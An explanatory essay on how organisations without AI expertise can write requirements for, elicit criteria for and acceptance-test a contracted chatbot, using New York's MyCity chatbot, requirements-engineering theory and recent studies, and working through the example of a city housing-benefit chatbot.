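# How non-expert buyers can specify and verify what a contracted AI system does

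## What it means to order and accept a system whose behaviour is learned

Organisations such as hospitals, small firms and city governments now buy AI systems that they could not build, and most of them employ nobody who could inspect a system's inner workings. They still have to state how the system should behave, choose a company to provide it, and decide on delivery whether they got what they asked for. Engineers have developed methods for doing this with ordinary software over several decades. Requirements engineering is the work of finding out and writing down what a system has to achieve, and acceptance testing is the check that a customer makes before paying. Both were developed for software whose rules a programmer writes by hand. A chatbot learns its behaviour from training data, and it is not obvious how much of these methods still applies.

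### New York's business chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City put a chatbot on its website to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The City of New York (2023) announced it as a pilot of its first citywide AI chatbot, part of a larger overhaul of digital services called MyCity. Officials promised owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages.

The following March, reporters from two news outlets asked the chatbot whether a business may take its workers' tips and whether it may refuse cash. It answered yes to both, although both are illegal in New York (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). It also said landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which the law allows only in rare circumstances. City staff then put a more prominent warning on the page, telling visitors not to treat the answers as legal or professional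 advice, but the chatbot told the reporters that they could use it for professional business advice.

Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas", according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), but he kept it online. By September 2024 more than 19,000 people had asked it questions, according to official testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024).

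It is hard to say exactly who built New York City's chatbot. According to the journalist Jule Pattison-Gordon, Matthew Fraser, the city's technology chief, said that an internal team led the work with outside partners, and that Microsoft supplied the interface and OpenAI the underlying technology. A co-founder of the firm Nuvalence said that his company had partnered with the city's small-business department on the tool. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation, could not establish what the city had paid Microsoft. New York assembled its chatbot from other companies' parts, including the part that produced the answers, so it bought the chatbot only in a loose sense.

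The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) covers the whole MyCity project, including its chatbot. When auditors asked the chatbot about a restaurant's rubbish, it said it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question word for word. The query "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" produced nothing useful, but moving "kid" to the end produced a full reply. The technology office objected that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate week after week. The auditors replied that the office had based this figure on the number of recorded prompts rather than the number of questions people asked. Based on questions, the rates for August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%.

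The auditors also reviewed the paperwork for the wider project. The city had paid one consultancy $2.5 million under contracts that required project plans, cost estimates and a roadmap, but the office could not show that it had received any of them. It replied that it worked in an agile way, settling requirements as it built, and had never expected such documents. Agile development is a respectable way to build software, but what the office expected did not match what the contracts required.

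In January 2026 New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the city's AI chatbot "functionally unusable", said it cost around half a million dollars and planned to shut it down. The city had taken it down by 4 February (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026).

### What the buyer wants and what the system must do

Suppose another city pays housing benefit to tenants on low incomes. Its housing office gets more calls than the staff can answer, and most callers ask one of a few dozen questions, such as who qualifies, how much a household may have in savings, or what to do when someone's hours at work change. The head of the office wants a chatbot on the city's website. She knows the benefit rules thoroughly, but nobody in the office could train or examine an AI model. A local software company offers to set up the chatbot. It would rent a language model from a large AI developer,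 connect it to the city's benefits pages, and write the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. Two of the benefit rules are that a household with more than $10,000 in savings cannot claim and that a tenant must report a change in income within 30 days.

The city is the principal, or buyer, meaning the organisation that pays for the system and on whose behalf it should act. The software company is the supplier. The chatbot is a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes from training and not from rules in code. A requirement is something the buyer wants to be true in the world once the system is in use, for instance that tenants who rely on the chatbot do not miss out on money the rules give them. A specification states what the system itself must do to bring that about. An acceptance test is an agreed test whose result decides whether the city takes the chatbot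 and pays. The University of Ottawa's glossary entry *acceptance testing* similarly describes customers testing software to decide whether it is acceptable enough to pay for.

A requirement states what the buyer wants to be true in the world, while a specification states what the system must do, using only events it can detect or control. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates the difference with the turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, but the computer that controls the turnstile cannot detect anybody entering. It can only detect a coin in the slot or a push on the barrier, and lock or unlock the barrier. The zoo's requirement therefore cannot serve as an instruction to the programmer. But nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push it while it is locked, so the software can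 meet the requirement by keeping the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins inserted.

The general framework followed in a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", whose history Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, recounts. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write its central relation as

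D, S ⊨ R

D stands for the facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊨ means "guarantees": there is no situation in which D and S are both true and R is false. For the housing chatbot, a first attempt might read:

- **R:** A tenant who acts on the chatbot's answer does not lose benefit that the rules give her.
- **S:** Every answer about a benefit rule agrees with the city's benefits pages. Where the answer depends on something the tenant has not mentioned, the chatbot asks for it.
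- **D:** The benefits pages give the rules now in force. Tenants describe their circumstances correctly and understand the answers.

Suppose a tenant with $6,000 in savings asks the chatbot whether she can claim. The benefits page gives the limit as $10,000, but the chatbot answers that nobody with more than $5,000 qualifies, so she does not apply. Everything in D was true, and the failure is in S.

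A second tenant runs into a different fault. In April the city council cuts the time for reporting a change in income from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates the web page. In May the tenant asks the chatbot how long he has, and it answers 30 days, the figure still on the page. He reports on day 25 and loses a month's benefit. The chatbot met its specification, as the supplier had promised, but D was false, and that was the city's mistake.

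A tenant who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot cannot tell whether the fault lies in the source material or in the model, and neither can most outsiders. New York had required shops to accept cash since 2020, well before its chatbot launched. When the chatbot got this law wrong, nobody could tell from the answer alone whether the city's pages had left the law out or the model had departed from what was on them. For a buyer, the difference determines who has to fix the fault and who pays for it.

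Failures of D also occur in systems whose behaviour is not learned. *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020), which is university teaching material, includes a simplified version of the 1993 accident of Lufthansa flight 2904. In this version, the requirement was for reverse thrust to be available exactly when the aircraft was moving on the runway, and the specification made it available when sensors detected the wheels turning. This meets the requirement only if the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. The plane landed in Warsaw on a wet runway, and its wheels at first slid over the water instead of turning.

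### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether the supplier built the system to its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the system does what people needed. Buyers easily confuse the two. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 wording of the two questions as "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?"

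Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, uses the terms of the formula to divide verification and validation into two checks each. Verifying means checking that the program satisfies S, and that S together with D yields R. Validating means checking that people found all the requirements that matter, and all the relevant facts about the world. The housing office could verify its chatbot by asking it 300 questions and comparing the answers with the benefits pages. But if a third of its callers speak little English and nobody wrote that down, the chatbot could get all 300 right and still be useless to those callers.

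Validation must reproduce the conditions of real use. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), writing for systems engineers, ask whether a product satisfies the customer's needs when representative operators run it in a representative environment. The operators of a public chatbot are residents who type on phones, make spelling mistakes and leave out many of the facts. An acceptance test of tidy questions written by housing staff at their desks would not include the summer-camp query that New York's chatbot failed on.

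The two checks can also disagree without either being wrong, because an answer can match the official pages and still not help the person who asked. While New York's technology office was reporting accuracy above 95%, 50 of the 70 users who rated an answer in July and August 2025 gave it a thumbs-down. Users asked more than 2,200 questions, and only this small, self-selected group rated an answer, so their votes do not give the failure rate.

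### When nobody writes the rule

In a hand-written benefits calculator, a line of code refuses anyone whose savings exceed 10,000. The head of the housing office may not be able to read that line, but she can hire someone who can. Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024), in *How mature is requirements engineering for AI-based systems?*, call ordinary development deductive, because programmers translate explicit requirements into code, and AI development inductive, because the system learns from data. A language model is a very large set of numbers, adjusted in training until the model predicts its training text well. None of those numbers is the savings limit. The supplier can put the limit into the model's standing instructions, or supply the right page along with the question, but these only make a correct answer more likely and don't guarantee it. This is why Bennaceur and colleagues describe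 the specification, S, as often underspecified in learned systems. What the two parties wrote down leaves much of the behaviour open, and training settles the rest in ways that neither of them chose.

The answers also vary. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and chatbots usually pick among the likely ones partly at random, so two tenants who type the same question can get different replies. Some of the variation in New York may instead have come from the city's repeated updates to the data behind the chatbot. If the hand-written calculator handles $6,000 in savings correctly today, it will do so for every tenant until someone changes the code or its data. One correct answer from a chatbot is much weaker evidence that the next tenant will get a correct answer, and that tenant may also word the question differently.

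No supplier could honestly sign S with the word "every" in it, so S must state a rate instead, such as at least 95 of every 100 answers agreeing with the benefits pages. But a specification that allows some wrong answers cannot guarantee that no tenant loses money by following one. At 95% accuracy, the 2,200 questions that New Yorkers asked in those two months would have received about 110 wrong answers.

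An accuracy rate also depends on the mix of questions people ask. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each type of question, weighted by that type's share of the total. Suppose nine in ten questions to the housing chatbot concern forms and opening hours, where it is right 98% of the time, and one in ten concerns income and savings, where it is right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.70, or 95.2%. If a large employer closes and the share of income questions doubles, accuracy falls to 92.4% although the chatbot has not changed. The mix of questions is therefore one of the facts in D, and the buyer is better placed than the supplier to know it. The rate also depends on the denominator. In the dispute over New York's figures, one chatbot's accuracy for a single month was above 95% or as low as 84.8%, depending on what the office divided by.

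All of this assumes that somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Software testers call whatever supplies the right answer an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one the test oracle problem. Without an oracle, testers can collect answers but can't tell whether they are correct. The reporters in New York could use the law as their oracle, because it is clear on tips and cash. In the housing office the oracle is an experienced caseworker. She can answer a question about the savings limit at once, but one about a tenant with irregular earnings and a lodger may take her an hour, and a colleague may disagree with her conclusion. The auditors partly got around this problem by repeating their question about rubbish. If two answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a non-expert can see that, though this method misses any error the chatbot makes consistently.

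### What the supplier knows and the buyer does not

Economists use the term information asymmetry when one party to a deal knows things that affect its value and the other does not. The software company knows how many questions it tried before the demonstration and how many the system answered badly. The housing office sees only the demonstration, and public buyers often lack the experts who would know what else to ask for.

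Adverse selection can occur before anyone signs a contract. If buyers cannot tell a carefully tested chatbot from a carelessly tested one, they will pay only what an average one is worth. Careful testing costs money, so careful suppliers do worst at that price and tend to leave the market, which lowers the average quality. The economist George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970, using used cars as his example.

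Moral hazard arises after signing, when a supplier can put in less effort because the buyer cannot see how much it puts in. The software company might move the chatbot to a cheaper model, or stop reading through failed conversations. A contract can forbid specific shortcuts like these, but it will always be incomplete because nobody can list every situation in advance.

Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a further category in 1973: credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Their example was surgery to remove an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, and has to take the surgeon's word that the operation was necessary. The tenant with $6,000 in savings is similarly placed. She reads that she does not qualify, believes it and does not apply, so she never finds out that the answer was wrong and has no reason to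 complain. The housing office could find such errors by having a caseworker check a sample of the chatbot's conversations against the rules, but this takes up the working hours that the city bought the chatbot to save.

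## Finding out what the buyer wants

Before anyone can check the housing chatbot's answers, the head of the office has to say what a good answer is. She might start with "accurate, polite and easy to understand". A supplier could agree to that and still not know whether an answer about the savings limit should mention that a partner's savings count too, or whether the chatbot may refer every hard question to the phone line. Requirements engineers call drawing out such details elicitation, and they usually do it by interviewing people before development starts.

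People leave things out of interviews because they forget them, lack the words for them or find them too obvious to mention. Learned systems add another difficulty because buyers often discover what they want from an answer only when they read some.

### A classifier that nobody had a standard for

Brazil's federal government runs an online platform where citizens propose policies and vote on them. The platform has collected more than 60,000 proposals since 2023, too many for officials to read one by one. The publicly funded team that maintains it set out to build a classifier, a machine-learning system that would sort the proposals by theme.

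Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, traced that project over 15 months. They examined 43 artifacts, such as task descriptions, code changes, slides and meeting notes, and interviewed six people. They reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from the artifacts. The team had formally recorded only 38 of these (40%), and none of the 17 that concerned what would make the project worthwhile.

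The most important requirement was the list of themes. An early list "went through several hands", and when it seemed nearly finished, somebody rejected it as "not at all what I want, from a business point of view." The team eventually adapted a vocabulary that the federal administration already used. The director of the government body in charge said the body had suggested this vocabulary as the best available but did not think it was good. The director called it "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen."

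People expressed much of what they wanted by reacting to what the team showed them. Subject experts looked at a sample of classified proposals and called the results "still very far off", but nobody said how close would be close enough. One team member had expected "a high hit rate" and admitted that "we hadn't defined what that would be". Another found that officials learned nothing from hearing the classifier's F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy. Technical staff, managers and people worried about the platform's reputation each judged the results in their own way, without a shared threshold. Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence that anyone checked whether the classifier was useful to officials, or asked citizens whether the themes fitted their proposals.

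The first author had worked on the team as an engineer since January 2025 and conducted all the interviews. That gave the researchers unusual access, but colleagues may have softened their criticism. The artifacts also came from the technical side, so the 40% figure is uncertain because officials may have written down requirements that the researchers never saw. The finding that there was no threshold is more reliable, because the people who would have had to meet one described working without it.

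Brazil's team was not a commercial supplier, whereas a housing office would have a contract with one. But a contract alone is not enough, as New York's missing MyCity paperwork shows.

### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports the same difficulty. The researchers built a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output, and asked nine experienced developers to try it. The model's task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The developers chose criteria for a good result and graded outputs as good or bad.

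The nine developers needed criteria to grade outputs, but they kept changing those criteria as they graded, which the researchers named criteria drift. Five of them wanted to add a criterion when they met a kind of bad output they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of the five had a rule that the extracted entities must be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with a single exception. After seeing how often the model included other words, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another developer noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag symbol from a tweet while others gave only the name, and had to decide which was right, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

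Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if the developers had continued for longer, because the developers were adapting their standards to the outputs they saw, and a different model would have produced different outputs. They compare this to the way a court's standards keep developing as new cases arrive. Their study doesn't show whether they are right, since each session lasted about an hour and only three people went back to revise their criteria in the tool. All nine participants were developers working on a task that someone else had chosen. A caseworker who has applied the benefit rules for years might start with much firmer criteria.

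According to *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), many evaluation tools still ask users to state their criteria at the start, although users work out their criteria by engaging with the outputs.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, recruited ten subject experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers) and ten lay users who had previously sought help from a dietitian, nutritionist or tutor. Each participant read three requests, such as one from a woman with Crohn's disease seeking dietary advice. For each request, they spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer, then read three model-written answers and took about 15 minutes to revise the criteria or add new ones. Five language models went through the same two stages.

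Before seeing any answers, the experts set firm criteria that the requests did not mention, such as limits on added sugar in a breakfast cereal. Lay users cared more about plain wording, layout and cost, and the models' criteria mostly restated the requests. Reading the answers then led both experts and lay users to add criteria for errors and gaps. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. It would be hard to think of every bad diet in advance, just as the housing office could not list every way of misstating a benefit rule.

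But all three groups also began to write criteria that described what the answers already contained. One dietitian asked for a bulleted list of foods after seeing answers with one. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable before reading the answers, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards. Some of this was surely an improvement, because patients have to understand the advice. It also shows how strongly a few sample answers can affect what an expert pays attention to.

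### Does revising the criteria just fit them to the product?

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether their participants were discovering what they wanted or overfitting. In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Similarly, a buyer who writes criteria after seeing the supplier's product may just be describing that product, which will then pass because the criteria were based on it.

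Suppose the housing office first requires each answer to state every condition on the relevant benefits page. Of 60 trial answers, 42 do. The graders decide this is too harsh and change the requirement to "every condition that matters", which 57 of the answers meet. The pass rate has risen from 70% to 95% without any change to the chatbot.

The change could still be right if, for example, the missing condition is about lodgers and the tenant lives alone. But if it is the duty to report a change in income, she could lose a month's benefit. To tell the two cases apart, the office can ask for a reason that concerns the tenant, such as "she has no lodger", rather than one about what the chatbot can do, such as "it hardly ever includes this".

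Adding criteria can also inflate a product's score. If the graders like the chatbot's tidy headings and add a criterion for headings, the chatbot will pass it nearly every time and its average score will rise. Criteria added after graders discover a new error are much safer, because they make the test harder for the product that made the error.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs and, if the budget allows, return afterwards to look for errors and omissions. Ordinary users would contribute when they try the system out. The researchers have not tested this arrangement or whether criteria written early lead to better judgements, but it costs little and gives the buyer a dated list that anyone can compare later changes against. Revising under a rule like this seems better to me than never revising, since the first list will always miss some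 harmful errors.

### Whether an AI model can do the interviewing

A small office may not be able to afford a requirements engineer, but it can ask an AI model to interview its staff. *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. Each of its 101 scenarios begins with a customer's short request for a website, which leaves out about six important requirements (632 across all scenarios). A language model plays the customer and answers questions using the list of hidden requirements, but volunteers nothing. The model under test asks one question at a time, for up to 20 turns, and its score is the share of hidden requirements it uncovers.

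The best of the seven models, DeepSeek V3.2, found 32% of the requirements. GPT-5.2 found 13% although it used almost all of its 20 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 found 8%. None found more than about 1% of the requirements about visual style.

The researchers checked the simulated customer by replaying 33 real interviews and comparing when it disclosed a requirement with when the real interviewees did. Agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That is reasonably good, though a talkative real customer might reveal more without being asked. Newer models may also do better than the seven tested.

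A later experiment suggests that the low scores depended a lot on how the researchers had instructed the models. In *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers gave GPT-5.1 a structured map of topics to ask about, which they drew up from descriptions of other websites. With the map and a procedure for choosing the next topic, the model found 69% of the hidden requirements, compared with 13% without them. With instructions based on common interviewing mistakes and no map, it found 52%.

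The map had an advantage on this test because its three main headings (interaction, content and style) are also the test's categories for hidden requirements. The researchers also ran a trial with six students, who rated the new interviewer above three alternatives. The students played clients, such as a salon that needed a booking system, so their ratings do not show whether the tool can uncover something a real client had not considered.

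Models can also help by rewriting what people have already said. Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, asked 26 people to write five requirements each for a new programming tool. GPT-4o then revised all 130. The participants generally preferred the revisions to their originals, and in 43% of cases said the revision had brought out something important they had left unstated.

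Participants reported factual or logical errors in only seven revisions. The ten experienced users reported six of these, out of 50 revisions they rated, and the 16 less experienced users reported one out of 80. The experienced users' requirements may have been harder to revise correctly, or the less experienced users may have missed errors. Missed errors would matter a great deal to a buyer who relies on a model because she lacks expertise. All the participants already used such programming tools and knew the revisions came from an AI. A tenant or a housing officer might find it harder to say what a revision had changed.

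Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, tried a more ambitious use at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of 12 staff interviews and a description of the company's software, and asked it to infer needs that nobody had voiced. It produced 104. Two company experts rated an average of 75% of them as likely to save time, though they agreed with each other only moderately (kappa = 0.54). The experts often complained that the model's reasoning lacked technical detail or assumed access to data it might not have.

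The same system also listed the wishes that staff had stated outright. At the best of four settings it found all of them, but about a quarter of the items on its list were not stated wishes. In two-thirds of the errors the researchers examined, someone had described work they did by hand and the model recorded it as a request to automate that work. In the housing office, a caseworker who explains that she rings tenants with irregular earnings to go through their payslips may be describing the part of the job that most needs a person.

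### A procedure for the housing office

These findings support having a model suggest topics and wording, and having someone who knows the work decide what stays. They also support Ferreira and colleagues' proposed remedy for projects like Brazil's, which is to agree early on how experts will review a sample of outputs and what result is good enough. For the housing office, that could work as follows.

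1. **Describe the present service and measure its errors.** The office takes 200 recent calls and emails, and a caseworker who did not handle them checks the answers. Suppose 6% were wrong. A demand for a perfect chatbot would then reject one that makes fewer mistakes than the staff. The sample also shows what people ask about, and the office should add extra income questions to it, because one in ten calls would provide only 20. It should record how many callers never got through, since they received no answer at all.

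2. **List who is harmed by each kind of error.** Staff can draft the list, but tenants and local advice groups should correct it. The errors below differ in who pays for them and in whether anybody would find out.

| Error | Who bears the cost | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells an eligible tenant that she does not qualify | The tenant, who loses the benefit | Probably not, because she never applies |
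| Tells an ineligible tenant that he qualifies | The tenant and the caseworker, who spend time on a hopeless claim | Yes, when the office refuses the claim |
| Gives too long a deadline for reporting a change in income | The tenant, who loses a month's benefit | Yes, but only after the loss |
| Refuses a question it could have answered | The tenant, who has to phone, and the staff who take the call | Partly, if the number of calls stays high |
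| Gives a correct answer that the tenant cannot follow | Tenants who read little English | Rarely |

An overall accuracy rate would count all of these errors equally. The office can use the list to see where it can tolerate some failures and where almost none.

3. **Grade a first batch of real outputs.** Two caseworkers separately write down their criteria before they see any answers. The supplier's trial version then answers 60 questions that the office, not the supplier, has picked from real enquiries, with names removed. The caseworkers grade each criterion separately, because some of the developers in the study by Shankar and colleagues struggled to keep all their criteria in mind at once. They also check every answer against the benefit rules. Practice alone may not make them accurate: the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) grew more familiar with their criteria over two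 rounds without necessarily judging better, and found answers more credible when these cited more sources. A few tenants should read the same answers and explain in their own words what they would do next.

4. **Revise the criteria and keep a record.** For every change, the office notes the old wording, the new wording and the reason, which has to concern tenants or staff. Somebody who has not read the chatbot's answers approves any change that makes a criterion easier to meet. The caseworkers then regrade the whole batch, so that the first answers and the last face the same standard. They try the revised criteria on a second batch of perhaps 30 new questions, ideally mixed with answers written by staff or produced by another chatbot, so that one product does not set the standard. If that batch reveals another serious kind of error, they revise once more.

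5. **Freeze the criteria before the acceptance test.** The head of the office signs and dates a final version, including the result that will count as good enough, and gives it to the supplier. The test uses new questions, because the supplier has already seen the trial ones and may have tuned the chatbot to them. Caseworkers will probably still notice things they wish they had included. Those go on a list for the next version and do not change the result of this test, whichever side they would favour. If the supplier replaces the underlying model before the test, the office grades another small batch first, since a new model may make mistakes that the frozen criteria do not cover.

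## Turning wishes into testable requirements

Suppose the housing office writes that "the chatbot should be accurate and know its limits." A chatbot that answered every question with "I can't be sure, so please call the housing office" would fully satisfy this wish. It would never misstate a benefit rule and would always admit its limits, but tenants would still have to make all the calls they make now.

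In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) discuss an app claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that an app that always reported its absence could score about as well across the whole population while missing every case. They identify four decisions behind the word "accurate": which measure to use, how to balance several measures, which data to measure on, and what score is enough. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number, so suppliers make most of these decisions themselves. A buyer who writes "accurate" into a contract leaves the same decisions to its supplier.

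### Seven ways to write a requirement

The table gives seven forms a requirement can take. A bad chatbot could meet a requirement in any one of these forms, so most buyers will need to combine several.

| Form | Example for the housing chatbot | A bad chatbot that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | If a tenant mentions a change in income, the answer gives the deadline for reporting it. | One that puts the deadline at the end of a very long answer |
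| Labelled examples | The chatbot agrees with caseworkers' answers to 200 real questions. | One that goes wrong on lodgers, whom none of the 200 questions mentions |
| Measure with a threshold | At least 95% of answers agree with the benefits pages. | One whose errors all fall on tenants with irregular earnings |
| Relation between answers | Rewording a question does not change the answer. | One that tells everybody they do not qualify |
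| Limits on the conditions of use | The requirements apply to questions about housing benefit in English or Spanish. | One that invents answers about eviction |
| Requirement on data | The chatbot always works from the current benefits pages. | One that has the right page and misreads it |
| Priority rule | If an answer cannot be both short and complete, completeness wins. | One that answers everything with three screens of text |

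The great advantage of a written rule is that a caseworker can read and correct it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes rules in ordinary language as expressive but ambiguous, and formal rules as precise but hard to write for open-ended tasks. Wording such as "user-friendly" gives a tester nothing to check. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) looks at the safety claims developers publish about their models, and first identifies which ones an outsider could check just by putting questions to the model. The head of the housing office can check her own rules in a similar way, by trying to think of a question and an answer that would break each one. If she cannot, the rule is not yet testable.

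Benefit rules also depend on one another. For example, whether a lodger's rent counts as income may decide whether the tenant is over the income limit. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tested how well models apply written rules to a scenario. Scores fell from 68.1 when no step depended on an earlier conclusion to 28.0 when three steps did. Questions that need several rules therefore warrant a separate requirement.

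Labelled examples record judgements that caseworkers can make but would struggle to put into words. The number of examples can be misleading, though. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build software that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, by urgency. The test set had 17,942 rows, but a program had made them all from nine sentences by varying things like the greeting and the date. The project's specification also asked for a million training examples. The program produced them in 130 seconds, but they failed four of the specification's nine quality checks. The project had only 165 sentences that a speaker had written the way patients talk. A buyer who asks for 10,000 test questions may likewise get a few dozen questions reworded, so she should ask for a number of distinct situations.

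Suppliers of learned systems know requirements best in the form of a measure with a threshold. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, defines a whole specification as a set of test cases, a list of measures and a threshold for each measure. A system is acceptable if it meets every threshold on those cases. The measures stand in for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as fairness, and *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that they may not match what people meant.

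A single measure is especially easy to satisfy in the wrong way. Bayizere's project accepted any model that recognised a high enough share of critical cases (its recall). One model passed by labelling almost every urgent case as critical. A threshold for precision, the share of cases labelled critical that really are, would have exposed this. *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI* (Maalej, Pham and Chazette, 2023) suggests agreeing on levels of both measures for each release, for instance precision of 80% to 89.9% in the first and above 90% in the second, with higher recall each time.

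Testing a relation between answers, as the New York auditors did by repeating a question, is easy because nobody has to know the right answer. Bayizere's model changed its urgency rating for 31.5% of messages when only the capitalisation changed, and for 21.0% after a single typo. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dong and colleagues that gave language models several versions of each task and counted a task as solved only if the model solved every version. Scores fell by up to 61.8%, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the steadiest model. Part of any such fall comes from requiring several correct answers at once. If a chatbot is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get three wordings of a question all right only 91% of the time (0.97³), so the threshold for groups of wordings should be lower than the one for single answers.

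Engineers of self-driving cars call the conditions a car is designed to operate in its operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes using a description of these conditions, with probabilities attached, as the requirements document, so that testers can draw their cases from it. For the housing chatbot, the document would cover languages, subjects and how often each kind of question comes up. Tenants will also ask questions outside these conditions, so the document has to specify how the chatbot should handle them.

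For *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), Vogelsang and Borg interviewed data scientists about how they gathered, documented and tested requirements. According to Alenezi's summary, they concluded that requirements must cover both the training data and the data a system receives in use, and that analysts should work out what performance is achievable before anyone promises it. The housing office has no say over how a large developer trained its language model, but it does control the benefits pages. The main data requirement therefore falls on the city, which must update each page within one working day of a rule change.

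Checklists can help a buyer think of such things. In *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Romao, Araújo and colleagues (2026) used a checklist of 60 concerns at a Brazilian cybersecurity company. The people involved thought it improved communication but still found it hard to turn the concerns into concrete requirements.

Buyers most easily forget priority rules, which settle conflicts between other requirements. Models already rank instructions by where they come from, such as by putting the operator's standing instructions above a user's message. In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 followed the higher-ranked instruction in 97.2% of conflicts. But "keep answers under 150 words" and "mention every condition that matters" both come from the buyer, so they have the same rank. They will conflict in the first complicated case,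 and unless the buyer has decided which one takes priority, the model may settle the conflict differently from one tenant to the next.

### Goal models and tracing a failure

Goal modelling breaks a broad goal into smaller ones until a single person or component can be responsible for each. This shows why each requirement is there and who should act when something goes wrong, which a list of requirements does not. Bennaceur and colleagues build on goal modelling in their framework REAL ("Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail"), which they demonstrate on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians.

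The top goal is that pedestrians can cross safely. To meet this goal, a camera system trained on images must detect the crossing, and a hand-written controller must then brake. The model also records an assumption about the world, that the camera can see the crossing.

The researchers then look for failures. A program combines pedestrians, weather and movements into scenarios, favouring those that lead to collisions or late braking. A failure counts only if the scenario is one that the car should be able to handle. Moderate fog qualified and extreme fog did not. When several failures have something in common, the researchers name it as an obstacle, O, which they define by

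D(θ), S ⊨ O and O ⇒ ¬R

Here θ describes the scenario, and D, S and R are again the facts about the world, the specification and the requirement. The obstacle is present in that scenario, and the requirement fails whenever the obstacle is present. For example, the camera system consistently missed children, and the obstacle was that a pedestrian can look too small in the picture.

An obstacle can have remedies in four places: the data, the model, the system around the model, and the requirement.

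- **Data.** Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children ended the collisions in the scenarios that had failed. Training on 50 examples achieved almost nothing.
- **Model.** A larger model detected more but still braked too late at short distances. The researchers blame its slower processing, but the extra 1.6 milliseconds per image amounts to about two centimetres of travel at 50 km/h, so there was probably another cause as well.
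- **System.** Braking gently whenever the camera system was at least 30% confident cut collisions with children from 100% to 8% of runs, without any retraining.
- **Requirement.** The researchers wrote down how good visibility has to be for the safety guarantee to apply.

This is one simplified example in a simulator. No real stakeholders took part, the researchers did not compare REAL with another method, and they leave language models to future work. The bookkeeping carries over easily, though. A goal model for the housing chatbot could be as simple as this:

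- **Goal:** A tenant who acts on the chatbot's answer does not lose benefit.
  - The chatbot recognises which rules the question involves (supplier).
  - It asks for any missing fact that those rules depend on (supplier).
  - It states the rules as the benefits pages give them (supplier).
  - *Assumption:* The pages give the rules now in force (the city's web team).
  - *Assumption:* Tenants understand the answers (housing office).

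Suppose a tenant types, "they cut my shifts, can i still get help with rent". The chatbot correctly tells him that he can, but does not mention that he must report the change within 30 days. He doesn't report it and loses a month's benefit. The page was up to date and he understood what he read, so the failure belongs to the first line under the goal. The obstacle is that tenants describe a change in income without calling it that. The supplier could switch to another model or add examples of how tenants talk. The office could also, without any knowledge of AI, ask for a reminder of the deadline in every answer about work or add everyday descriptions to the written rule.

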